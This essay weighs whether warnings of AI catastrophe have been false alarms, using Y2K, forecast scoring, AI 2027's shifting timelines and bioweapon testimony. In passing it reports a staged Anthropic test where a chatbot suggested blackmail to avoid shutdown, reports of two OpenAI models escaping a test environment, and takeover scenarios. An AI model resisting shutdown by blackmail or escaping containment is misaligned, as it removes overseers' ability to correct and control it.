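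A warning may also look like a false alarm because people heeded it and prevented the harm. This is why people still argue about the Year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and programmers feared that on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900 and crash systems at banks, hospitals and power stations. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few problems. Defenders answer that those countries used a lot of software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. They can also cite some failures, such as a hospital computer in Sheffield that gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. The bug was clearly real, though some of the money was probably wasted.

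### Five quiet years and one failed cure

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance each year, another gives it 1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Five years then pass without a disaster. Both forecasters thought this could happen, but the second thought it more likely, so the listener should multiply the odds favouring the first by (0.90/0.99)^5, or about 0.62.

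Suppose someone promises a cure by a certain date with 90% confidence, a sceptic gives it a 1% chance, and the date passes without a cure.

| What happened | Chance the bolder speaker gave it | Chance the sceptic gave it | Odds favouring the bolder speaker, as a share of their starting value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five years with no disaster | 0.90^5 = 59% | 0.99^5 = 95% | 62% |
| No cure by the date | 10% | 99% | 10% |

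If the listener initially gave the bolder speaker a 50% chance of being right, that chance falls to 38% in the first case and to 9% in the second. It would take about 24 years without a disaster for the person who warned of one to lose as much credibility as the person who promised the cure lost in a day.

The calculation assumes that one of the two forecasters is right, that the yearly risk never changes, that each year is independent, and that the listener learns nothing else. It also assumes that nobody made the disaster less likely. If precautions had halved the risk that each forecaster estimated, the odds would fall only to 79% of their starting value.

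The promoter of the cure loses more credibility because of the 90% confidence. Someone who warned that AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2027 would lose just as much if it hadn't happened by then.

A constant yearly risk also poorly describes what most people who fear AI believe. They expect little danger of extinction until AI systems can outdo people at most kinds of work. Both they and the sceptics would expect a year with weaker systems to pass without catastrophe, so such a year is little evidence for either side. The date when the more capable systems arrive is easier to check, which is a good reason to judge forecasts of capability separately from forecasts of harm. Tying the danger to future systems also lets anyone who warns of AI keep postponing the test of their warnings.

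### The charge

The accusation that AI safety advocates have "cried wolf" comes in two versions. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo gave the general one, saying that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world too. The moderator, *Times* columnist Kevin Roose, described a more specific one, saying that people were starting to discount the warnings because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

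Andrew Ng co-founded Google's deep learning team and is one of the best-known teachers of AI. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in The Batch, the newsletter he founded, he argued that talk of extinction was scaring young people away from the field. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, even though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to groups that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. By his account, a British study found that the extinction message had "largely failed" and that warnings about warfare and the environment worked better, so he expects to hear more of those.

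Ng also argues that false alarms do damage. He blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other fuels. People can dispute the number, but the comparison supports his point well.

### Three replies

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the safety movement's concerns, looked for failed predictions of catastrophe. She found that some Victorian doctors had thought train travel could drive passengers mad, but she found no credible expert who had expected trains or electricity to end the world. She then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that met her standard. The most prominent warnings of 2023, including the open letter that called for a six-month pause, gave no date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks,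 did give dates that year, but for AI smarter than people. He expected it in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proved wrong before 2043.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that her search was small. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and many of her followers agree with her. The lack of dates also has a drawback as a defence, because authors can't earn credit for warnings that could never be proved wrong.

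Hastings-Woodhouse did find some mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for AI models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations, although a model above that level was already free to download. She is right that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, but a legislator who heard the proposal could reasonably conclude that its supporters thought such models were dangerous. She also thinks that if AI capable of disempowering humanity does not appear within about ten years, it will be fair to say that her own side, the safety community, cried wolf.

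Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks people should be less ashamed of false alarms. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a needless call, it is worth tolerating up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. She worries that people who see a real but unlikely danger keep quiet to protect their movement's reputation. She would prefer to collect many predictions from each person or movement and score them.

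One reader answered that the neighbours, not the shepherd, have to come running. The flock might matter enough to the shepherd to justify calling at a one-in-a-hundred chance of a wolf, but it matters less to the neighbours, who might reasonably stop coming once fewer than one alarm in ten is real. The shepherd can therefore be right to give a warning that the neighbours are right to ignore. Human extinction is different because the neighbours would lose everything too. They would then disagree with the shepherd mostly about how likely the wolf is, and a scored record of warnings would help to settle that.

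Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, worried in 2023 that the movement's publicity might have been "too successful too soon". He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. He imagined a year like 2028 in which people had enjoyed AI's benefits, nothing terrible had happened, and the politicians who had spoken up looked silly just as the real danger approached. Others in the movement replied that AI would keep getting more impressive, so the concern wouldn't look silly. He agreed that this was plausible or even likely.

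### Should an urgent message admit uncertainty?

Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it might take decades, and then to explain why governments should act anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks forecasters should emphasise their uncertainty. Their opponents within the movement say that politicians don't act on hedged language. They think only technical people will hold an overconfident claim against its author, and that voters and regulators matter more.

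The vaccine experiments support the advice to hedge, though playing down uncertainty may win a policy more support in the short term. The two sides may really disagree about how soon a catastrophe would come, since someone who expects one within two years has little reason to protect their reputation beyond that, unlike someone who expects a long campaign.

Stronger claims tend to attract larger audiences online. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Few of the people who saw the new title will have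 known that the model was in a staged test.

### "AI 2027"

The best-known dated warning is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 forecast of the next few years as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" account of what then happened.

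In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. In the darker of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The 2027 dates are therefore about capability, and the date for the harm is three years later.

The authors meant 2027 as the single most likely year but gave more than half of the probability to later years. Many readers still took it as a firm prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

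| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Around the start of 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had backed down. *The Guardian*'s headline was that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The authors complained that reporters had compared their old most likely year with their new median, which exaggerated the change. The complaint was fair, but both medians had moved later, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. The authors had also chosen to put the year in the title, so they had more reason than most to expect that people would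 remember it and forget the caveats, as happened with the 1976 date in the cancer advertisement.

But between 2018 and 2024 both men also moved their forecast dates decades earlier, whereas the National Cancer Institute tended to replace a missed deadline with a later one.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's first nine months and estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario allowed 21 months to get from April 2025 to the start of 2027. At 65% of the speed, the same progress would take about 32 months, until late 2027, and the events predicted for 2027 would stretch into the middle of 2029.

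Some of AI 2027's individual forecasts were poor. It predicted that the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. Its forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's yearly revenue was closer to the actual figure of about $20 billion. In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall speed of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. It also acknowledged a clear miss in the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, but it published the spreadsheet, so anyone can check the grades.

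Meanwhile, the forecasts had begun to move earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A much bigger revision followed on 10 November, based mainly on a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They now all think that AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027. Each puts the chance of AGI before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

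They deserve credit for changing their minds in public and in both directions. But less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the model deserves only modest trust. The new evidence also has gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

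The full title of the November update says it "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is bolder than a 35% to 65% chance of AGI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do, a wrong prediction will be hard to judge.

AI companies make dated forecasts too, and safety researchers don't always believe them. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, while giving the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Anthropic's forecast was about capability, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has now warned of harm on a similar schedule. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Christiano said in November that AI systems could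 take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. If November 2027 passes without a takeover, critics will quote this warning, and most will probably leave out the probability he gave, even though how much credibility he should lose depends on it.

### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the steps needed to make a biological weapon. Extrapolating over the next two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, he saw a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers put suitable safeguards in place.

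Other warnings that summer had thin evidence behind them. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training got chatbots to suggest, within an hour, four viruses that might cause a pandemic and ways to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using a search engine. In a better test, published in January 2024, the RAND Corporation asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. It found no significant difference in how workable their plans were.

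AI models then improved quickly. In April 2025, an OpenAI model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took a test of practical virology. The next month, Anthropic put stricter protections on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic did this 22 months after Amodei's testimony, slightly before the period his warning covered.

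But answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit research group, gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

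Amodei was roughly right about what the models would know. Nobody has shown that AI supplied all the missing pieces by 2026, though the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. No large biological attack planned with AI is publicly known, but Amodei warned of what could happen without safeguards, not that an attack would happen. The leading companies then added safeguards, so the lack of an attack can't show whether he was wrong.

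### Who was listening in late 2026

METR's second report of the month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and concerned public models. It updated METR's measurements of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original measurements had shown this length doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgment, and METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful.

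Rapid progress supports forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon. It is much weaker evidence for forecasts of extinction, because a sceptic can accept all of METR's numbers and still expect people to stay in control.

Politicians have nevertheless taken up the warnings about harm:

- On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and said a tipping point might be close (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).
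- *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that month which said a runaway improvement in AI could threaten human survival.
- Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by early December, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. None of these is law.

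The people who give the warnings also have access to legislators. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with Hinton among the speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Kokotajlo's predicted dates had slipped, but he still testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later, according to AI Futures Project.

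A year earlier the movement had looked much weaker. Reporters for an *MIT Technology Review* article, summarised in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, interviewed 20 people who worked on AI safety and governance and asked whether they were frustrated that policymakers no longer seemed to listen to them. Something like the embarrassment Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared for 2028 arrived early, but it didn't last.

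Perhaps some of the people who warned about AI have gained credibility, but politicians had other reasons to pay attention. AI had visibly improved, and Fortune (2026) mentions reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a surge of anger at AI companies from both left and right, and notes that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. A senator who worries about jobs may find a warning about extinction useful without believing it. The interest also has limits. Common Dreams quotes Paul Williams, who runs a public policy group, complaining that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months.

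Polls can't show whether dated warnings that proved wrong have reduced trust in AI safety advocates, because pollsters usually ask about AI and the companies that make it and seldom about the people who give warnings. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That may hurt the credibility of AI company heads when they warn of danger, but it doesn't measure trust in academics or campaigners. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible worries about AI. But people can trust someone who warns of a distant danger and still worry more about their jobs. To detect a loss of trust in safety advocates, pollsters would have to ask the same questions about them year after year.

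### Who gains from a warning

Critics also question the motives behind warnings about AI, and Ng lists several possible ones in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Large companies may want rules that burden smaller rivals and developers who give their models away. Founders may hope to impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world would seem valuable. Others may want attention or to sell services that help companies follow new laws. Ng adds that an individual's motives are hard to guess and that he would rather debate the policies themselves.

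In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to persuade Americans that his rivals' alternating current was deadly. He seems to have believed it, but the warning also served his business. Ng's complaint about open models fits this pattern well. A company's warning that its own product might kill everyone is harder to explain as a sales tactic.

Safety groups receive money because people fear AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on organisations that take the risk of extinction seriously. One such organisation, the Future of Life Institute, planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, which could benefit if strict rules hurt its rivals.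 These are real conflicts of interest. But many of the donors were worried before they gave, so their donations may be evidence that the movement persuaded rich people years ago, rather than that each new warning brings in money.

The evidence is mixed on whether warning about AI helps companies raise money. Anthropic has warned of catastrophe for years and sold its shares at a very high price, but investors were also buying a fast-growing business. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was not worried about AGI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has long dismissed such fears. Neither company had trouble raising money for AI. OpenAI, whose leaders once warned of extinction, has since backed a political fund that attacks safety advocates as "doomers", which suggests that frightening people is not a reliable way to sell AI.

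Some people have risked their own money to warn about AI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A slowdown could easily reduce the value of their shares. This is fairly good evidence that they were sincere, but people can sincerely overpromise, as Sidney Farber seems to have done when he spoke of a cancer cure.
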